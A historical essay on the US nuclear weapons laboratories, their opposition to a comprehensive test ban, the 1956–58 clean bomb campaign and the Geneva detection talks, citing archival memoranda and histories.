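# Nuclear weapons laboratories, the test ban and the Stockpile Stewardship bargain

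## What the laboratories did and what nuclear tests were for

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California design the nuclear warheads of the United States. A third laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, engineers the non-nuclear parts. From 1945 to 1992 the design laboratories tested their warheads by exploding them, at first mostly above ground in Nevada and the Pacific and later beneath the Nevada desert. Since the 1950s governments have sought a comprehensive test ban, which would forbid nuclear explosions in every environment. For about four decades the directors and leading scientists of the laboratories, especially Livermore's, argued against one.

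The laboratories had opposed a test ban, but in the 1990s their directors told President Clinton that they could maintain the arsenal without tests. The government committed to Stockpile Stewardship, a programme that keeps existing warheads in service through experiment, inspection and computer simulation. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) gives the programme's planned cost as $4 billion to $5 billion a year. Victor Reis had led the planning as an assistant secretary of energy. Critics say the money bought the directors' support. Whether they are right depends partly on why the laboratories had opposed a ban, and therefore on what testing did for them.

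### Two rival design laboratories

Scientists at Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 1945 the physicist Norris Bradbury succeeded J. Robert Oppenheimer as director and gave priority to improving fission bombs, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms. Edward Teller, a physicist on the wartime staff, wanted the laboratory to concentrate on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that also uses nuclear fusion. Bradbury asked Teller to stay and lead the theoretical work. According to *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018), an account written at Los Alamos, Teller declined because Bradbury would not agree to twelve fission tests a year or abandon fission weapons for the hydrogen bomb.

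The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October Teller told colleagues that the Soviets seemed to be progressing at least as fast as the Americans, and in January 1950 President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. Teller and allies in the Air Force then pressed for a second weapons laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the weapons programme, resisted.

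According to Washington Monthly, Teller thought Los Alamos was not committed enough to the hydrogen bomb and, with help from the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, persuaded Congress to create a rival. Livermore's own historian considered that kind of story partisan and incomplete. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) gives more weight to Lawrence and to the Livermore site. In 1950 Lawrence had obtained a disused naval air station there, forty miles from Berkeley, for a giant particle accelerator meant to produce nuclear materials. The accelerator never ran without trouble, and the AEC ended the project in 1952. Meanwhile, a group of young Berkeley physicists had used the site to prepare an experiment for a 1951 test in the Pacific, which was a complete success.

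So when an AEC commissioner approached Lawrence about a second laboratory in December 1951, Lawrence could offer buildings and people. His former student Herbert York, who had helped direct the experiment, drew up a modest plan for a laboratory with as few as 81 staff, whose main task would be to support Los Alamos with measurements. Oppenheimer and the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, had led the opposition to a second laboratory, but both later testified that the combination had won them over. Teller recalled, in a Web of Stories recording, that Lawrence left the arguing to him and promised full support if permission came. Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people, a projected budget of $600,000 and no precise mission.

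Livermore's first designs failed. On 31 March 1953 it exploded its first device on a steel tower in Nevada, and more than half of the tower was still standing (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2002). The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives the device's yield as 200 tons. The second Livermore device, eleven days later, did no better. Los Alamos devices in the same series yielded between 11 and 61 kilotons (thousands of tons). A third Livermore device, tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, yielded 110 kilotons, while every Los Alamos device in that series exceeded a megaton (a million tons). Bradbury, angry at magazine claims that Teller had rescued the hydrogen bomb, wrote that year that the three experiments had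 failed because the work was not detailed, patient or accurate enough.

The failures hardly affected Livermore's growth. Hacker found that by 1954 it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, double the previous year's. It made its reputation later in the decade with the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, which had to be small enough for a submarine to carry.

From then on the government had two laboratories with almost the same job. In the MIT thesis *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis attributed their different ways of working to the demands of the armed forces, support for competition in Congress, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's standing as the "second lab". Because Livermore was not supposed to repeat what Los Alamos did, it had to look for new ideas, and in weapon design new ideas most needed testing.

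The University of California ran both design laboratories under contract during the Cold War, and industrial contractors ran Sandia. Congress funded the laboratories through the AEC until 1974, then briefly through a successor agency, and from 1977 through the Department of Energy (DOE). Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE, has overseen them. The armed forces specify what a warhead must do, and the laboratories design it.

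Demand for warheads was steady during the Cold War. Reis and colleagues count about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types, built by an industrial complex that employed more than 100,000 skilled workers. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2025), newer designs typically replaced deployed warheads before the end of their service life. How long a warhead would last became a pressing question only when the replacements stopped.

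### How a two-stage weapon works

A modern thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, has two stages inside a heavy case. The first stage, the primary, is a fission bomb. Its core, called the pit, is usually made of plutonium and is surrounded by chemical high explosive. The explosive squeezes the pit until a chain reaction starts, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In most modern primaries, a small quantity of fusion fuel then burns and releases many more neutrons, which split more of the plutonium before the pit flies apart. This is called boosting, and Los Alamos first tested it in May 1951.

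The primary gives off an intense burst of X-rays. The case briefly traps them, and their energy compresses and ignites the second stage, the secondary, which supplies most of the yield in a large weapon. The largest US test, of a two-stage device at Bikini in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times the 15 kilotons of the fission bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

The secondary depends entirely on the primary to ignite it. If the primary falls short of its intended yield, the secondary may fail to ignite, and the weapon then delivers a small fraction of its designed force. Most later arguments about ageing, reliability and very small tests are therefore about the primary.

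### What the tests were for

Between July 1945 and September 1992 the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, 28 of them jointly with the United Kingdom. Some underground tests used more than one device, so there were 1,149 detonations in total. There were 77 tests in 1958, just before a moratorium (a halt that a government declares without a treaty), and none in the next two years. The average was about one a week from 1962 to 1970, about 22 a year for the rest of the 1970s and 17 a year in the 1980s. The Nevada site is still used for other experiments. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground there to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

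DOE classifies each detonation by its main purpose:

| Purpose | Detonations |
|---|---|
| Weapons related | 890 |
| Weapons effects | 100 |
| Safety experiments | 88 |
| Plowshare (civil uses, such as excavation) | 36 |
| Joint tests with the United Kingdom | 28 |
| Vela Uniform (detecting underground tests) | 7 |

The largest category covers several activities that we need to distinguish to follow the later debates. The most basic was development, in which a team built a device based on a new idea and exploded it to check its calculations. One example is the 1951 test that the Berkeley physicists helped to measure, which showed that a fission explosion could ignite a small amount of fusion fuel. The device was never meant to become a weapon.

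A proof test came later, when a design was nearly ready for production, and checked that the weapon as engineered gave the expected yield. Even in the 1950s, the laboratories did not always proof test a weapon. Meade reports that Los Alamos produced four emergency hydrogen bombs for the military by 1954, and that three were proof tested that spring while the other entered the stockpile untested.

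Effects tests were usually done for the Department of Defense, which wanted to know what a nuclear explosion would do to its equipment. For a 1972 test called Diamond Sculls, engineers built a tapering pipe 2,000 feet long inside a Nevada mesa. Radiation from the explosion travelled down it to chambers full of experiments, and fast-closing doors then shut out the debris. Safety experiments tested whether a weapon would produce a nuclear explosion in an accident, for instance if a fire or a crash set off its chemical explosive. In a series of four in 1955 and 1956, two devices gave no nuclear yield, which was the desired result, one gave the equivalent of 36 grams of TNT, and the last gave the equivalent of a ton.

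The remaining purpose, and the one the sides later fought over hardest, was to check weapons already in the stockpile. DOE's list has no separate category for it. In a brochure on underground testing, Los Alamos National Laboratory described field tests as "a final reliability check" that exposed problems which calculations and laboratory work could not. A tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, states that the United States did not explode weapons to establish statistical confidence in the stockpile. These statements can both be true, because one explosion can reveal a serious fault in a design, but estimating how often a given type will fail takes many explosions of that type. The 890 weapons-related detonations covered more than 70 warhead types, which is fewer than 13 per type on average, and most were for development. How many tests really concerned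 reliability became a separate dispute in the 1980s.

Fetter (1992) writes in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* that tests also gave weapon scientists a chance to maintain their skills, a purpose that no official table includes.

### What a ban threatened

Testing shaped how the laboratories worked. In 1950, under pressure to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, a senior Los Alamos official proposed replacing slow, methodical calculation with "frequent real tests". The Pacific was too remote for frequent testing, so the AEC chose a site in Nevada, and in early 1951 Los Alamos exploded five devices there in eleven days. Designers could now try an idea, see the result and try again.

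A comprehensive ban would have broken that cycle. The design laboratories mainly produced new warheads, and the armed forces were unlikely to accept a novel design that was untested. A ban would also have removed the only check on a designer's work that colleagues could not overrule. Reis and colleagues call the tests "final exams" for the scientists and engineers as well as for the warheads. Young designers learned by predicting a yield and comparing it with the test result, and a laboratory that stopped testing would eventually have had no one left with that experience.

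Reis and colleagues estimated that the testing programme had cost about as much as its planned replacement, $4 billion to $5 billion a year. Los Alamos and Livermore also needed tests to compete with each other, because an explosion could show whose design worked. Livermore probably had more to lose if testing ended. Los Alamos already had many weapons in service, whereas Livermore had been founded on the belief that the country needed new ideas faster than one laboratory could supply them.

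The laboratories would have stayed open under a test ban. Bradbury observed in 1954 that a decision by Truman against the hydrogen bomb could have prevented full-scale tests but could not have kept scientists from thinking about the problem. Years later he told a congressional chairman, "One cannot tell scientists not to think!" Theory, computing and non-nuclear experiments would all have continued under a ban, but the laboratories would have lost the proof that their results were right.

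### Three explanations for the opposition

One explanation is that the laboratories opposed a ban out of institutional interest, because it would have reduced their work, staff and standing, whether or not it was good for the country. If so, their opposition should have softened when a government offered other work on the same scale. Their arguments might also have changed from decade to decade while their conclusion stayed the same.

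Another explanation is that the directors believed what they said about the technology. They had seen confident predictions fail, including Livermore's in 1953, and doubted that anyone could vouch for a complicated device without exploding one occasionally. If so, their advice should have changed as better ways of checking warheads appeared, and independent scientists with access to the same secret data should usually have reached similar conclusions.

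The third explanation is conviction about the Soviet threat. Teller had feared since 1949 that the Soviet Union was catching up, and people outside Livermore shared his fear. In a 1954 press statement, Bradbury said that the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after the war, despite offers from universities and industry, believed that American security depended on a technical lead. He was defending the laboratory against charges of disloyalty and had reason to stress its patriotism, but the staff had passed up easier careers. If this explanation is right, opposition should have centred on Soviet cheating and advances, and faded once the Soviet Union was gone.

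The three motives are hard to separate because one person could have all of them. A physicist who thought testing vital to the country was more likely to join a weapons laboratory and to rise there, and could sincerely hold a view that also suited the employer. During the Cold War, each motive led to the same advice. The 1990s provide better evidence, but it is still ambiguous because the Soviet threat disappeared at almost the same time as the government offered the laboratories a large new research programme.

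### The attempts at a ban

| Date | Event | Effect on US testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | President Eisenhower begins a moratorium on 31 October, on the understanding that the Soviet Union will also refrain | None until September 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resume |
| 1963 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Continues underground only |
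| 1974 | The two countries sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in force from 1990 | Stays underground, with a limit of 150 kilotons from 1976 |
| 1977–80 | President Carter negotiates with the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom for a comprehensive ban; the talks end without a treaty | Continues |
| 1992 | Congress passes a nine-month moratorium and President George H. W. Bush signs it into law | Stops after a last test in September; President Clinton later extends the halt |
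| 1996 | Clinton signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 24 September | The halt continues |
| 1999 | The Senate declines to approve the CTBT in October | The halt continues without a ratified treaty |

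## The clean bomb campaign, 1956–1958

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. When a hydrogen bomb explodes near the ground, the fireball draws up soil or coral, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb. The heavier particles come down within hours, while the finest can drift round the world for months. On 1 March 1954 fallout from the 15-megaton American test at Bikini reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Scientists also began to trace strontium-90 in food and soil far from the test sites. Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of fission that collects in bone.

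Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, urged the United States to stop testing and, according to Time's *The Atom*, fanned public fears of fallout. In a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Eisenhower replied that testing at the current rate did not endanger human health, citing a National Academy of Sciences study by 150 scientists, and that the country needed better weapons because the Communist states had more soldiers. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, supplied further scientific backing in *Memorandum for the President* (Strauss, 1956). He reported that a group of American scientists had endorsed a statement on testing and fallout, and the White House released it to the Sunday papers of 21 October.

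Eisenhower won the election, but pressure for a test ban grew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), a newsletter article, lists appeals from Albert Schweitzer, the World Council of Churches, Japanese biologists and British trade unions with more than eight million members. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from about 2,000 American scientists. On 7 June 1957, members of the House of Representatives (1957) asked Eisenhower to support five steps "in the direction of survival".

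A halt to testing was also becoming practical. At disarmament talks in London, Eisenhower's adviser Harold Stassen was discussing suspending tests temporarily, and the Soviet delegation had agreed in principle to international inspectors on Soviet soil. On 15 June Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, said he did not think an international ban would delay the American intercontinental missile.

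Strauss had meanwhile found a technical answer to the complaint about fallout. In July 1956, after a series of tests in the Pacific, he announced that the United States was learning to make hydrogen bombs that produced much less fallout. The physicist Ralph Lapp mocked the idea as the "humanitarian" H-bomb. It strongly appealed to supporters of testing because, if tests could lead to cleaner weapons, concern about fallout became a reason to continue testing.

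### The White House meeting of 24 June 1957

Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and the Livermore physicist Mark Mills took this argument to Eisenhower on 24 June 1957. They had just testified before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the AEC. One member, Senator Henry Jackson, had recently visited Livermore and was impressed by the prospect of bombs "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". According to the historian Gregg Herken's notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Representative Sterling Cole, a former chairman of the committee, alerted Strauss to the testimony and the planned visit to the president. Eisenhower later said he had seen the three men because the committee asked him to.

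The meeting, which Strauss attended, lasted about forty minutes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the physicists said that the country already knew how to make a hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout. They said further development would make the fallout "essentially negligible" and strongly implied that this would take another four or five years of tests. At a press conference immediately afterwards, Teller and Lawrence spoke of weapons that were 96% "pure".

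Eisenhower took the humanitarian case seriously. He suggested that if clean bombs would spare bystanders, the United States might want to share the technology with "the other fellow". His visitors had not intended that conclusion, and outside the Oval Office Teller asked the president's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to tell Eisenhower that sharing it would not be a good idea.

On 26 June Eisenhower told reporters that scientists expected to produce "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, with no fallout to injure civilians. In two days the physicists had persuaded him to present a halt to testing as a sacrifice. He said a test ban might slow work on the clean bomb, but he would still try to negotiate one under strict conditions.

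John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had also heard the scientists' appeal and doubted it. He wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban, and on 1 July he wrote to Stassen in London. Stassen, who favoured an early halt to testing, kept negotiating. Eisenhower recalled in October that the administration had rejected Stassen's suggestion to accept one. By the end of the talks, the Western governments had agreed to offer a two-year suspension if the Soviet Union accepted inspection and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. The Soviet government refused the production cut-off, and the talks collapsed in September.

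The clean bomb was probably only one reason there was no halt in 1957, since the cut-off condition was a separate obstacle. But the clean bomb did give American officials a new public argument against a simple suspension. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called it stupid to speak of a clean bomb that did dirty things, and Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy commission, called the word "clean" shocking for a weapon of mass slaughter.

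Some of the sharpest criticism of Teller and Lawrence came from inside the weapons programme. On 23 July the Los Alamos chapter of the Federation, which had more than fifty members, sent a statement to Eisenhower, Stassen and members of Congress. The chapter accepted that testing had to continue while there was no disarmament agreement, but regretted that people could read the physicists' remarks as an indirect attack on the American proposals in London. It argued that technical improvements in weapons were insignificant compared with reducing the risk of war.

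### What "clean" meant

A clean bomb drew a smaller share of its yield from fission. Many fission fragments are intensely radioactive, and they are the main source of dangerous fallout. Fusion does not produce them. But in an ordinary hydrogen bomb of the 1950s, neutrons from fusion also split the uranium around the fusion fuel, and this fission supplied much of the bomb's energy. Designers could replace that uranium with a material that did not split. The bomb then produced far fewer fission fragments, but it also lost the uranium's energy.

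The amount of fission is the total yield multiplied by the fission share. A one-megaton weapon that is 5% fission therefore still has a fission yield of 50 kilotons, more than three times the 15 kilotons of the Hiroshima bomb. The following hypothetical cases show how much depends on the size of the weapon:

| Weapon | Fission share | Fission yield | Compared with Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton, ordinary | 50% | 500 kilotons | 33 times |
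| 1 megaton, clean | 5% | 50 kilotons | 3.3 times |
| 5 megatons, clean | 5% | 250 kilotons | 17 times |
| 100 kilotons, with a 10-kiloton primary | At least 10% | At least 10 kilotons | At least 0.7 times |

Small clean weapons were hard to make, as the last row shows, because the fission primary supplies a larger share of the total yield as the rest of the weapon shrinks. A large weapon could get a very low percentage of its yield from fission and still leave more fission debris than a small, dirty one.

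Eisenhower was unsure what the percentage meant. On 3 July he told reporters that a bomb which was 96% clean gave 4% of the fallout of "the original bomb". Two weeks later, while preparing for another press conference, he had to telephone Strauss to check. The *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) records the answer that the scientists were measuring the percentage against the yield. The two definitions give different results. If an ordinary one-megaton bomb gets half its yield from fission, that is 500 kilotons. A 96% clean bomb of the same size has 40 kilotons of fission, a reduction of 92% rather than 96%.

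The public claim also left out the radioactivity that fusion causes. Fusion releases many fast neutrons, which make the surrounding soil, water and air radioactive. In air, for example, they turn nitrogen into carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years. A Livermore designer told Herken about an attempt to trap the neutrons inside the bomb with boron. The boron could catch them only after a hydrogen-rich material had slowed them down. The designer said this put them back where they had started, because polyethylene, the material they had in mind, produced radioactive carbon in the explosion.

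Even a perfectly clean bomb would have killed by blast and heat. American clean bombs also would not have reduced fallout from Soviet bombs unless the United States shared the designs, as Eisenhower had suggested. Captain John Morse, an AEC staff officer who campaigned for clean weapons within the government, acknowledged that a clean weapon could theoretically be adjusted to be dirty.

### Weapons the armed forces did not want

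Clean bombs were heavy for their yield. Herbert York, by then Livermore's director, calculated in letters to the AEC that one would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb. A Los Alamos study in 1954 had estimated that cleaning up one existing design might reduce its yield by two-thirds to three-quarters. Of the two leading clean devices, Livermore's weighed six tons and Los Alamos's more than eight. Neither would have fitted on the missiles the armed forces were planning.

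Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned the AEC before the White House meeting that cleaner bombs inevitably meant lower yields. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Strauss ignored the warning. Bradbury was also sceptical of constant refinement. In January 1958 he complained that his laboratory used to tell the military what weapons it could have, but now took orders for whatever size and shape the customer wanted. He wrote that it would end up boasting of annual improvements like a car manufacturer, although "to the jaundiced eye, only the fenders have been changed."

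Eisenhower had similar doubts. In May 1957, a month before he met the three physicists, he asked Strauss whether the programme had reached the stage of "overrefining" its weapons, according to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957).

The armed forces showed little interest in clean weapons. Morse wrote in early 1958 that the stockpile contained none and would never contain many without a change of policy. That July the AEC commissioner Willard Libby reported a "remarkable breakthrough" in clean weapons from the latest tests. The commissioners agreed to try again to persuade the Department of Defense to ask for more of them, a reversal of the usual arrangement in which the military sought weapons from the AEC.

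Livermore's most important project was a dirtier bomb. York had told the AEC that the laboratory was close to a small, light hydrogen bomb that would fit the narrow nose of a missile. The design surrounded the fusion fuel with enriched uranium, which promised to double the yield for a given weight. Most of that yield would come from fission, so the fallout would be much worse. Livermore was developing its Polaris warhead, the W-47, for the 1958 tests.

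Teller's private lobbying suggests that he cared at least as much about the W-47 warhead as about clean bombs. After Mills died in the Pacific in April 1958, Teller still worried that Eisenhower might cancel the test series before Livermore could test the W-47. He asked Mills's widow to write to the president and urge him to complete the tests in memory of her husband's conviction that they must continue. She agreed to write and to be interviewed by the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst, but turned down an appearance on Kate Smith's television show as "undignified".

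The public heard that testing would make nuclear weapons less harmful to bystanders, but the weapon Livermore most urgently wanted to test would have produced more fallout for its size. Teller may well have believed in both the clean bomb and this weapon.

### The demonstration that never took place

Doubts about the 96% figure led Eisenhower to say on 3 July 1957 that if the United States tested again, he would invite any country to send instruments and measure the fallout for itself. In August he approved Hardtack, the Pacific test series planned for 1958 (Strauss, 1957, *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*). In September the AEC and the Department of Defense announced that a United Nations agency would choose a group to observe one of the explosions.

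The laboratories then had to work out how to prove that a bomb was clean without revealing how it worked. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957) sets out three methods:

- Observers could measure the total yield and the fission yield of a single clean explosion. The total could come from photographs of the fireball or the arrival of the shock wave. The fission yield could come from chemical analysis of the debris, or from the gamma rays that fission fragments give off between five and ten seconds after the explosion.
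- They could compare a clean explosion with an ordinary one of similar size, by firing about a dozen instrumented rockets through each cloud. They would then learn how much cleaner one was, without learning the absolute figures.
- They could compare the fallout that landed on the surface after two explosions. The AEC staff thought this the least convincing method, because the weather would differ between them.

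The first method was the most convincing but revealed the most secret information. Another country that knew both yields and collected drifting debris with its own aircraft could deduce important features of the design. The staff considered adding other materials to the fireball to confuse such an analysis. The rocket method protected secrets better, but it would cost about $1 million and require both weapons to perform as predicted.

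Neither laboratory was enthusiastic at first. Livermore initially replied that there was not enough time before Hardtack to do a usefully convincing job, although Mills wrote a week later that the rocket method was feasible if work began immediately. Darol Froman, Bradbury's deputy at Los Alamos, replied that the laboratory was making no preparations to help. He was unhappy about using a small, untested clean device in front of foreign observers, because the fusion fuel might burn badly and the explosion would then be dirty, with a large fraction of its yield from fission.

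Two leaders of the Los Alamos test division, Alvin Graves and William Ogle, told the AEC it could sacrifice significant information to convince the observers, settle for a less convincing method, or, as they recommended, draw out the negotiations with the United Nations until Hardtack was over.

A group of Los Alamos and Livermore scientists who met in October was more hopeful. They thought that with some precautions a demonstration need not reveal further important design information. But it would have to come close to "the magic number 96 percent", as they called the figure Teller and Lawrence had given reporters, and that required a previously tested device. They suggested a copy of the Los Alamos device of 1956 or a repeat of a Hardtack model.

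Livermore planned to explode the device on a barge in the middle of Bikini lagoon. Shields of lead and borated paraffin would absorb neutrons that would otherwise have made the seawater radioactive. The finished device weighed ten tons, not counting the shields. Senator Clinton Anderson, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, said on television in the spring of 1958 that if the AEC really believed Strauss's claims, it would test some clean bombs. In reply, Strauss in effect accused him of lying, and Anderson called Strauss "the modern apostle of McCarthyism" on the Senate floor. In late July Eisenhower cancelled the demonstration planned for the international observers.

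### Teller's article and Project Plowshare

While the laboratories debated the demonstration, Teller took the argument to a mass audience. On 10 February 1958 Life magazine published "The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests", which he wrote with Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist and Livermore consultant. They also published a book, *Our Nuclear Future*, that year. Teller became Livermore's director in the spring, which gave him more control over the laboratory's work and a stronger position for lobbying.

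In *Memorandum to the President*, written four days after the article appeared, presidential aide F. M. Dearborn (1958) praised Teller's case as brilliant and proposed a policy based on it. He wanted Eisenhower to announce that the United States would make and use only clean weapons once testing had made them possible. In the meantime, it would test underground or with clean versions, and would share the principles with the Soviet Union. Dearborn hoped to regain the initiative from the Soviet government and make it appear to be the threat to humanity.

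In the detailed case that Dearborn attached, Morse argued that fear of fallout prevented the United States from using nuclear weapons in small wars, and that clean weapons would free it to do so. This was a serious strategic argument, but it was unsettling for anyone who supported clean weapons on humanitarian grounds, because a weapon that officials felt freer to use might also make nuclear war more likely. Morse answered that fear of total destruction would still deter an all-out war.

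Morse also listed the justifications then in use for continuing tests, along with opponents' replies. One justification was "We test to retain laboratories and scientists." Morse thought opponents could easily turn this against the government, and he preferred to cite clean weapons. His list is direct evidence that officials regarded the laboratories' survival as a reason to test, but it does not show that this was Teller's own reason or that the laboratories had asked Morse to make the argument.

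Peaceful nuclear explosions provided another reason to continue testing. Livermore began Project Plowshare in 1957 to find civil uses for nuclear explosives, such as digging harbours and canals. Teller and Strauss had already discussed more fanciful schemes, such as blowing a hole in the mountains around Los Angeles to let out the smog. Morse predicted that small, clean "nuclear dynamite" would become commonplace, and warned that a halt to testing would block most of its uses.

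Plowshare depended on clean explosives because an excavation blast throws debris into the open air. The project also complicated any test ban. A device that digs a canal works on the same principles as a bomb, so the laboratories and their Soviet counterparts could keep learning about weapons under a treaty that allowed civil explosions. Banning those explosions too would mean giving up the benefits the engineers promised.

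Those benefits never came. The first Plowshare explosion, Gnome, took place 1,200 feet down in a New Mexico salt formation in December 1961 and the last in 1973, but the programme produced no lasting commercial use. The fission-free bomb did not arrive within a few years either. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) notes that Teller still held out the possibility in 1962. By then his main argument for testing was that the country needed lighter warheads.

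### A second source of advice

Until late 1957 Eisenhower relied on Strauss and the scientists Strauss favoured for most of his technical advice on testing. He had some contact with others, including Isidor Rabi, a Nobel prizewinner at Columbia University. Rabi chaired a science advisory committee that met the president from time to time but, unlike Strauss, had no regular place in the White House. In August 1956 Eisenhower told Strauss he thought the country could safely accept a test ban, because Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones.

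That changed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) describes a meeting on 29 October at which Rabi challenged the case for testing in front of Strauss. American scientists believed that the warhead for the new Soviet missile had a flaw that could let a nearby nuclear explosion set it off too early, with only a small yield. Rabi said that the Soviet Union seemed certain to find the feature its warhead lacked if it kept testing, and that his committee wanted the government to study an immediate halt.

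The physicists at the June meeting had described what the United States would gain from more tests. Rabi compared the gains on both sides and argued that American weapons would improve but the Soviet Union would catch up, so the country that was ahead had more to gain from stopping. Eisenhower replied that he had often said the same, but he was reluctant to reverse his policy suddenly, and Strauss questioned the study's assumptions.

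Rabi also told Eisenhower that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake. The president defended the two men as eminent in their field and asked whether the groups of scientists respected one another. He wanted the groups to meet and settle the matter. Eisenhower could see that the experts disagreed, but he had no staff of his own who could explain why.

In November Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his special assistant for science and technology. He also moved the advisory committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. State Department minutes show that Killian had attended a meeting with Eisenhower as a member of Rabi's group that March. The advisers were therefore already familiar with the subject, and they now had an office, a staff and direct access to the president.

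Early in 1958 a government panel under Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, studied the effects of a halt to nuclear testing. Bethe presented its findings to Eisenhower and the National Security Council with charts that Killian's staff had prepared. He later recalled that the president was interested, that only Dulles asked questions, and that most of the others listened in "stony silence". General Herbert Loper, one of the Pentagon's representatives on the panel, dissented strongly.

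Killian's committee met in April and concluded that a halt to testing would preserve, for a few years, a technical lead that the United States would otherwise lose. It did not recommend stopping before Hardtack, because neither the AEC nor the Pentagon would have accepted that. The campaign's most tangible success was that the laboratories would complete Hardtack, a large test series that included the Polaris warhead, before any halt began.

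By then testing was doing more diplomatic damage. On 31 March the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, had announced that it was stopping them. Dulles discussed the situation on 26 April with four senior outside advisers, among them John McCloy and the former defense secretary Robert Lovett. In a State Department memorandum (1958) four days later, he told Eisenhower that Killian had argued persuasively that further testing would help the Soviet programme more than the American one. The advisers thought that any military gains would be slight and that the political losses might leave the United States morally isolated. Dulles recommended offering to suspend testing, with inspections, after Hardtack.

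Dulles had opposed the clean bomb argument since June 1957, but a secretary of state could not easily overrule physicists on what their weapons needed. Killian's advice gave him the support of a respected group of scientists, so he could argue that a halt to testing would bring diplomatic benefits without sacrificing security. Teller's standing had also suffered. On 12 April the Buffalo Evening News reported in a headline that his influence with the president had waned after an "error" on the clean bomb.

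Strauss continued to plan for more tests, and in June he showed Dulles a schedule that included underground explosions in Nevada in the autumn. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958), Eisenhower had approved the schedule on condition that Dulles did too. Dulles agreed but insisted that the government remain free to suspend testing after the Pacific series. Strauss left the AEC at the end of the month.

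In July American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a ban. Lawrence, who had been at the June 1957 meeting, was one of the three leading American delegates, and Bethe was surprised to find him willing to accept a ban. Another delegate, Robert Bacher, reported that after a week or two the American group agreed on all the essential points. Lawrence had long wanted more contact with Soviet scientists, and this may have influenced his change of position as much as the technical evidence did.

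On 22 August 1958, the day after the Geneva scientists finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, provided the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. He would extend the halt a year at a time if the two sides set up an inspection system and made progress on disarmament. The negotiations were to begin on 31 October. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records that by December Teller had turned to a different objection, that the American scientists at Geneva had overestimated how easy it was to detect an underground test.

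## Hidden tests, the moratorium and the price of the 1963 treaty

By the end of 1958 the argument over a test ban had shifted from fallout to cheating. In September 1957 Livermore had exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier inside a Nevada mesa, and the rock contained the radioactivity, so fallout was not a reason to ban tests of this kind. According to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), Teller spent much of 1958 telling the AEC and Eisenhower that moving tests underground would achieve the main purpose of a ban. Ogle was a leader of the Los Alamos test division, so he knew the subject firsthand but was not a neutral judge of Livermore.

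Underground tests put little or no debris into the air for other countries to collect, so those countries would have to recognise the tests from the shaking of the ground and might miss small ones. On 29 August 1958, a week after Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, Teller wrote to General Alfred Starbird, the head of the AEC's weapons division. He argued that nobody could detect and identify tests of a kiloton or less, and that an agreement should permit explosions up to at least 100 tons. Starbird replied that announcing such a rule would be politically unacceptable.

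### What the Geneva experts found

The scientists who met at Geneva in the summer of 1958 had to decide whether instruments could detect violations of a test ban. An underground explosion and an earthquake both send waves through the earth, but an explosion first pushes the ground outward on every side, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The scientists concluded that a network of about 180 control posts, some on ships, could monitor underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the site when the instruments could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

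The experts had essentially one underground nuclear test to go on, Rainier. More data came when the laboratories rushed to test before the moratorium, carrying out 37 detonations in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October in the Hardtack II series. The largest underground explosion yielded 19 kilotons. Panels of seismologists found from the signals that the network would be less sensitive than the experts had described. In January 1959 the United States released the new data at Geneva and suggested that the network's limit was closer to 20 kilotons than to five.

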